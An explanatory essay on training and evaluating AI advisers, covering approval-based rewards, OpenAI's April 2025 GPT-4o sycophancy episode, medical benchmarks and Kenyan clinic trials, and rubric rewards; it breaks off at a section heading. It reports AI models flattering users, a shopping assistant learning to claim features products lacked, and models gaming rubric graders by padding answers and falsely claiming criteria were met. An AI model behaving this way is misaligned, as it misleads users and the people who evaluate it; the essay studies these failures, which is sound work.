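$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

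where *π* is the probability that an adviser gives advice *a<sub>i</sub>* in situation *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome that followed.

Researchers can use an old adviser's data to estimate how a new adviser would perform, without waiting for a new trial. Suppose the old adviser recommended price cuts to 80% of shopkeepers and a new product to the other 20%, at random. Average profit was 24,000 shillings among those told to cut prices and 26,000 among those told to add a product. If the new adviser would reverse the proportions, each shopkeeper in the new-product group gets a weight of 4 (0.8/0.2), and each in the price-cut group gets a weight of 0.25 (0.2/0.8). The estimated average profit under the new adviser is 0.2 × 24,000 + 0.8 × 26,000 = 25,600 shillings, compared with 24,400 under the old one.

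This is more promising than it may sound because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so saved conversations can contain some of the randomization that a comparison needs. That randomization helps compare one piece of advice with another, but not advice with no advice, unless the adviser sometimes randomly gave none.

The method also becomes much less precise as the two advisers diverge. The unequal weights in the example make 1,000 conversations about as informative as 308 conversations with the new adviser. If each conversation contained ten independent choices like this one, the weights would multiply, and the effective sample size would be about 1/130,000 of the number of conversations. Off-policy evaluation therefore works better for choosing among a few standard recommendations than for evaluating a new model's long conversations. It also needs a reported outcome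 for each conversation, or another strong assumption about the users who never came back.

### Ignored advice and obedient users

Under the definition above, good advice that the owner ignores is worth nothing. One argument for this standard is that people often ignore advice for reasons the adviser should have considered. A suggestion to buy a delivery van is useless to an owner who can't get a loan. The researchers in Kenya instructed their mentor to avoid costly and high-tech solutions for this reason. If training rewarded advice only for how well it would work when followed, the model might learn to recommend the van even to owners who can't afford it.

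Rewarding outcomes creates a different problem, because the adviser can improve its score by becoming more persuasive. If the share of people who follow its suggestions rises from 30% to 60%, the average benefit of a good suggestion doubles, and so does the average harm of a bad one. A developer could measure the rise in compliance within days but might not notice the harm for months, so any training signal based on early behavior would tend to favor persuasion over better advice.

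People are already quite likely to follow AI advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of participants reported following even the advice that an AI grader classified as high-stakes. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In an exploratory analysis, participants were also more likely to act after conversations with more flattery, although this doesn't prove that flattery was the cause.

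Outcome rewards are safer than compliance rewards because they at least penalize persuasion that makes people worse off. But they still depend on choosing the right outcome. An adviser trained to raise profits would be rewarded for talking a shopkeeper into opening on Sundays, even if the shopkeeper had been closing to spend the day with their children. Training the adviser to respect that choice would require a reward that includes what the shopkeeper wants, which does not appear in the shop's accounts.

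## GPT-4o and advice trained on approval

Few chatbot companies can see a user's accounts, let alone learn how a career change turned out. But they can easily learn whether the user liked the answer, because ChatGPT and similar services let people rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on those ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

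### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in check. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

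OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good before its release. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well.

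The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure success by thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and it then scores higher on a test that counts clicks. OpenAI's main warning was the expert testers' doubts, and it released the model despite them.

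OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. The problem took only two days to find because people can recognize gross flattery on sight, without waiting to see how a user's decision turns out. Milder flattery could have lasted much longer.

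In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release, pay more attention to hands-on testing, and block a launch over bad behavior even if the A/B results were good. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this a primary focus. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the new reward based on users' clicks, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery that reward caused.

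### How approval turns into flattery

Approval is a reasonable proxy for good advice, since people usually dislike wrong or confusing answers, but it fails when the good answer is unwelcome. Suppose that in 80 of 100 conversations the user has no mistaken belief and prefers the better of two answers 90% of the time. In the other 20, the user is wrong about something and, 62% of the time, prefers an answer that agrees with them to a better one that corrects them. Approval then picks the better answer about 80% of the time overall (0.9 × 80 + 0.38 × 20). Training on it will improve most conversations and raise the average rating, but it will make answers worse in the 20 conversations where the user is wrong.

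Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild preference can become a strong habit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the gap between two answers' rewards matches how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(\text{agreeing answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_C)}}$$

Here *r<sub>A</sub>* is the reward for an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and *r<sub>C</sub>* is the reward for one that corrects it. If the agreeing answer wins 62% of the time, the gap is about 0.5. In an idealized training run, the probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* then changes to

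$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *β* measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the model originally agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. With *β* = 2, training multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>2 × 0.5</sup>, or about 2.7, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With *β* = 4, it agrees 65% of the time. If people had preferred corrections by the same margin, the stronger training would have cut agreement to about 3%.

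Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less on the others. Approval training can therefore make a model more honest, and on most of these prompts the reward favored correction. But these questions had known answers, which makes it easier for a rater to prefer the truth.

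When a broken program passes a unit test, a programmer can fix the test. But a reward model that scores flattery highly may be predicting its raters' preferences perfectly, so collecting more ratings from the same people won't help. Thumbs-up data always comes from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when that person rates the answer, because they are more likely to share a mistake in it.

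Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%. However, someone has to know that the belief is false, which is feasible when a user has misremembered a capital city but not when they believe that quitting their job is the right decision.

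### Flattery in personal disputes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these more personal questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the eleven models tested took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one exchange from the study, about someone who had left their trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and criticized the park. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home.

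In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so training on those ratings would favor the sycophantic model.

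The experiment measured intentions, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Everyone also talked to one of the two models, so the critical model may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. The results suggest that a cooler tone would not solve the problem, since a warm or neutral style made no significant difference to people's judgments in a related experiment with written scenarios.

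The eleven models belonged to the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the 51% is not an estimate for the models of late 2026, which may be better or worse. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy increased with a model's size, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that the trend depends on the setting. The survey also warns that a test of surface agreement can mistake politeness for endorsement of a false claim, and recommends varying the position the user takes. A test that looked only for praise could make the opposite error, because it would miss Claude Mythos Preview's habit of elaborating on users' flawed assumptions.

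### Complete answers and later performance

An assistant can also please people by doing all the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomized trials of how people perform after losing such help. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so they could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The other two trials were similar, but one used reading comprehension instead of fractions. The table shows how the 1,060 people in the analysis did on the unassisted problems.

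| Trial | People analyzed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three trials, people with the assistant did better than people without it while they had it, and worse once it was removed. The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping in the second trial was small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for reduced persistence is weaker than for reduced performance.

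In the second trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. The people without AI had also just practiced on their own for ten minutes, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost ability. A developer that rewarded GPT-5 for results during the assisted problems would not see how people did on the final ones.

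In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how much AI help 132 participants could get while using logical clues to put six objects in order. Some had no AI, some could ask it to reveal the position of one object, and others could ask for three. Each request reduced the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point. On later puzzles without AI, the group that had been able to reveal three positions did about as well on average as the group that never had AI. The group that had been able to reveal only one did somewhat worse, though the evidence is marginal (*p* = 0.08). So giving less help did not protect people's skills. Wu and colleagues suspect that the small hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

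Performance varied more clearly with how often people asked for help. Those who asked on over 40% of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for non-users with similar starting ability. Light users did at least as well as similar non-users. The researchers randomly assigned how much information the AI gave but not how often people used it, so heavy users may have been people who were struggling or losing interest anyway. The more informative AI also widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants, because the weaker ones used it earlier and more often.

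Other forms of help may leave people better off. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment on diagnostic decisions in which some participants received advice from an AI and others received feedback after each case. When participants later worked without the AI, those who had received feedback scored about 8 percentage points higher, although the paper does not conclude that they had become better diagnosticians.

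People can reasonably like advice that makes their decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can lower the quality of a decision by replacing a person's own research too soon. Suppose someone has to choose between two options with no idea which is better. An afternoon of research would make them 90% likely to choose correctly, and they consider the afternoon worth 15 percentage points of accuracy. Without AI, they do the research, because it raises their chances by 40 points. If an AI adviser is right 80% of the time, the research adds only 10 points, so they skip it. Their accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but they have saved an afternoon they valued more than those 10 points. A high rating from them would be sincere, but a company that wanted to improve decisions would be training on the wrong measure.

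### Ratings in hindsight

People may give better ratings once they know what happened. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers learned within a few rounds how much to rely on an AI's advice. With most personal advice, however, people find out late, or never, whether it was right.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences of advice instead of waiting for them. In ordinary training on approval, a user talks to the adviser and then rates it. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the user first makes a decision, another model simulates what follows, and then the user or a separate evaluator rates the adviser. An adviser can get a high immediate rating by making someone too optimistic, but it gains much less from this if the rating comes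 after the disappointment. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but the adviser's claims must not influence it.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products. The customer had one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was

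$$U = \frac{\text{price of the cheapest suitable product}}{\text{price paid}}$$

If two televisions both had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer would score 1 for choosing the cheaper one and 0.77 for choosing the other. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. A small model trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average score fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings gave a lower average rating of 0.41 but an average customer score of +0.18.

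They then had 200 people shop with the help of another small model, trained in one of the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score, *U* | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Satisfaction right after the decision was almost identical, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser.

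The method still left room for deception. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable option, although its information showed that a $770 one also had them. The simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so the customer had no way to find out about the cheaper one. People who act on real advice rarely learn about the alternatives either. Liang and colleagues also tried showing full information about all the products, which is easy for three dishwashers in a database.

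Shopping was a favorable test in other ways. The simulator only had to look up whether a product had a feature, and the experimenters had decided what each customer wanted. The models tested were small and are now old. A model also produced the training ratings. In a separate check, that model's preferences matched the human majority in all ten scenarios, but these were simple purchases. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

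*AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) proposes a similar approach to relationship advice. A separate model, trained on records of how real conversations affected the people in them, would predict whether a reply is likely to make someone defensive or help repair a rift. For advice about a job offer, a simulator would have to predict how the employer and the user's own wishes will change over several years. If it could do that reliably, the user might prefer to see its predictions before deciding.

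## Medical advice and tests that include the person

Most patients can't tell good medical advice from bad, so their approval is a weak reward. But doctors can grade the advice and researchers can track what happens to patients, so medicine has some of the most thorough tests of AI advice. The HealthBench benchmark grades written answers, an Oxford-led trial gave chatbots to members of the public, and two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave clinicians an AI tool.

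| Test | What researchers measured | What a good result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | How many of doctors' criteria an answer meets | Doctors would approve of the answer |
| Oxford trial | People's choices in written medical scenarios | People choose better with a chatbot than without one |
| First Penda study | Errors in clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans | Clinicians make better decisions with the tool |
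| Second Penda study | Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days | Patients do better when their clinician has the tool |

AI models did very well on HealthBench, but only one of the other three tests found a clear benefit on its main measure.

### Grading answers in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Doctors wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part and that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. An answer can earn up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or lose points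 for doing something harmful. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria the answer meets, and the total becomes a score between 0 and 1.

OpenAI checked this grader, GPT-4.1, against doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader and the doctors agreed 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as for doctors with each other. The grader is about as reliable as another doctor, but that is not a high standard. By a simpler count, doctors split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases where several had judged the same answer on the same criterion.

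Few of these splits came from some doctors being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation mattered more. It is hard to grade an answer without knowing enough about the patient, and these problems multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5. Real medical uncertainty made no difference.

Scores have risen quickly in OpenAI's own tests, from 32% for GPT-4o to 60% for o3 and 67% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the September 2024 models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, the best models' answers outscored the doctors'. This is a poor comparison of medical skill because doctors don't usually write long chat replies at work, but it shows that models can write answers that doctors rate highly.

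### The Oxford trial

HealthBench grades only the model's next reply in a conversation where the patient's side is already written. In a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, real people wrote that side. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, for example about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as calling a family doctor or going to an emergency department.

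When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified the right condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using the models chose the right action less than 44% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

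The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems in the conversations. People often didn't know what information the model needed. Small differences in how they asked a question produced very different answers. The replies often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart.

These problems can affect the outcome more than a model's knowledge does. Suppose someone mentions the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the person picks it out of the reply 70% of the time. The chance of success is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 40%. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would add less than two percentage points. Asking better questions, so that the model learned the decisive symptom from 80% of people, would add about 13.

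The participants were not ill, and might have tried harder if they had been. But they had a doctor's description of the symptoms, which real patients lack. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, though there are signs that first replies are still a weak point.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three more recent models on four invented patients. One patient first described vomiting and suggested food poisoning. The patient mentioned only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can make vomiting an emergency. All three models began with home-care advice, with no questions about chronic illness or medication.

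Nine of the 12 first replies to the four patients gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask first, that number fell to zero. The instruction also asked for a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, and the number of conversations containing one rose from zero to ten. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues tested each model only once per patient under each condition, so the results are more a demonstration than a measurement, but they suggest that developers can fix part of the problem with little effort.

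The models in the Oxford trial did much better alone, but their 94.9% came from complete descriptions written by doctors. A system that makes the decision itself would still have to get that description from the patient, so the result doesn't by itself show that people should let the model decide. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A better interviewer would therefore help both an autonomous system and one that leaves the choice to the patient.

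### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

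Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 50% of their visits had a treatment error, compared with about 57% for clinicians without it. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

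Most of the improvement came only after Penda worked on how clinicians used the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians with the tool left about as many serious problems unresolved as those without it. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group whose clinicians couldn't see the tool's output. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a benchmark of its answers would not have measured most of this gain.

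It was less clear whether the AI improved patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients for this follow-up.

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues used patients' outcomes as the main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds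 of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit. It makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely, though a small effect remains possible.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits did see better work in the AI group. Clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and similarly improved odds for the treatment plan. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But patients with a fever were not clearly more likely to receive the right antibiotic treatment.

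Better decisions may not have shown up in outcomes partly because most patients recover anyway. In the first study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet in the second, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Most of those errors must have been too minor or too slow-acting to cause a failure within two weeks.

Some benefits are also too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer at Penda who says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospitalizations and deaths. Trials of business advice have the same sample-size problem, though less severely.

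Clinicians also lost some of the value of the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged the clinicians' choice of whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. Clinicians often passed up good advice despite their medical training, though a lack of training might have kept the Oxford participants from recognizing it.

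*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare (2026)* describes a trade-off in choosing what to measure. Measures close to the model's output are easy to attribute to the model, while those that matter more to patients, such as the death rate, are affected by many other things. Expert ratings of clinicians' decisions are a reasonable compromise for evaluation but too slow for training, because each one requires a clinician, a patient and a reviewer.

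### Turning a rubric into a reward

A model can grade an answer against a rubric in seconds, however, so developers can use the score as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this in medicine and science. The simplest version of their reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *x* is the question and *y* the answer, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion that checks for a known answer, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

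One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table uses a shortened version of the rubric to grade two invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780, while Answer B recommends 150 and explains why but leaves out the formula.

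| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that the blood test shows severe acidity | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 3.9 in total | 1.3/3.9 = 0.33 | 2.6/3.9 = 0.67 |

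The safer answer rightly gets twice the reward. But if the other attempts in a GRPO group averaged 0.2, training would still make the dangerous answer more likely, because its reward would be above average.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 23.9% when trained on marks out of ten from a judge model, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. It scored highest, at 35.9%, when the judge used a rubric that another model had written from a reference answer and chose an overall mark instead of adding up the rubric's weights. Training with doctors' own rubrics worked about as well, at 34.8%, while training with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave only 32.0%.

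Models can therefore write the checklists, which makes the method easy to expand, but they write better ones when someone has already supplied a good answer. A good answer is easier to supply for a question about a drug dose than for one about a job offer.

Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, a model trained on them might do well there just by learning what such graders reward. But models trained with rubrics also did better on a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, scoring up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the simple mark. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that using automatic checks for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. Researchers have also trained models with rubrics to follow complicated instructions and answer questions in the humanities.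 These results weaken the premise that advice can't be rewarded quickly and inexpensively, though it is less certain that the reward is accurate enough.

### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and had three leading models check the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the share of the model's newly gained credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. A stronger grader kept the share between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic.

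Better grading did not solve the whole problem. The three checkers also compared the answers of the model trained with the strong grader to those of the original model. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become about one point more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and almost three points less concise. Its HealthBench score still rose until the end of training. A model's score on a rubric benchmark can therefore rise while its answers get worse, at least as judged by other models.

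Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics usually reward. Over 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. A doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer more easily than all the ways it could mislead someone. A model can then gain points by adding facts and by including a standard line about seeing a doctor in every answer. HealthBench is less lopsided, but about 76% of its weight still goes to things an answer should include.

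Adding more warnings to the rubric may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from their AI-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric's criteria even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. Late in one training run, all eight attempts received full marks on 41% of the questions. The model could then learn nothing more from the rubric on those questions, just as it can't learn from tests that all eight of its patches pass.

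Researchers are working on defenses. The same paper regrades suspicious answers with a judge that must quote the text supporting each point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each step so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations between clinicians and models. The benchmark's score adjusts for length, which should reduce the reward for padding.

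### Expert approval and uplift

A more basic objection, which would remain even if these exploits were fixed, is that a rubric rewards answers that experts approve of, not uplift, the difference a tool makes to a person's results. A thorough explanation of why a drug is right could get full marks but change nothing if the clinician had already chosen it. A one-line warning about an allergy the clinician had overlooked might save the patient but score badly for completeness.

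In Penda's early tests, clinicians began to ignore the tool if it raised too many concerns, even reasonable ones. Penda therefore made the tool more lenient about gaps in patients' histories and let it show just a green mark when it found nothing wrong. Training on a rubric that mostly rewards completeness would instead push a model to raise more concerns. Cursor Tab learned when to stay silent because programmers' rejections lowered its reward, but a rubric for written answers has no such penalty unless someone includes one.

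Rubrics can account for the user, though. A rubric could give points for asking about medication before recommending home care, or for making one clear recommendation instead of listing six possibilities. Trials like Oxford's can show which criteria are missing, and a developer can then use the improved rubric to grade millions of attempts. That would be much cheaper than running a trial for every version of the model, and it might close much of the gap between the quality of the model's answers and the quality of users' decisions.

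It is hard to check whether the new criteria help. Even a trial as large as the second Penda study would probably be too small to show which of two rubrics was better for training the tool.

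## Advisers trained on simulated users and on other AI systems

Testing every version of an adviser on people takes too long, so some researchers leave people out of the training. They have a model simulate the user, or they train the adviser to help another AI system. Both methods produce a reward within minutes, but the reward measures only how well the advice works on an AI system.

### CollabLLM and the rest of the conversation

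Training on human preferences usually rewards one reply at a time. This discourages useful questions, because a reply that asks what the user wants contains less of an answer than one that guesses. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the whole conversation turns out:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\,R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\,\big]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the assistant's reply and *g* is the user's goal. A user simulator and the assistant continue the conversation several times. Each continuation is an *f*, and the reward is the average score *R*\* of the resulting conversations. That score has three parts:

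$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + E$$

*S* measures how well the final result matches a known answer or target document, the middle term penalizes length, and *E* is a judge model's rating of engagement from 0 to 1.

Suppose a guess leads to working code in one of three continuations, with a length penalty of 0.4 and a mark of 0.3. Its reward is 0.33 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.23. A question that leads to working code in two of three, with a penalty of 0.3 and a mark of 0.6, has a reward of 0.67 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.97. In one real case, a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also removed common words, which the user had not requested, and the final code was wrong. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its code passed every test. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply preferred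 the guess.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to help with documents, code and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user and was given a goal that the assistant couldn't see. In simulated tests, the trained model's accuracy in mathematics was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model instructed to ask questions. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit at a reasonable cost.

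They then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the original model when it had instructions to ask questions, partly because it kept asking unnecessary ones.

The trained model had some of the same trouble. After training only on code, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about a passage, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%. The method also needs a target for *S*. A finished article can supply one for a writing task, but someone deciding whether to change careers has no equivalent.

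### How simulated users differ from people

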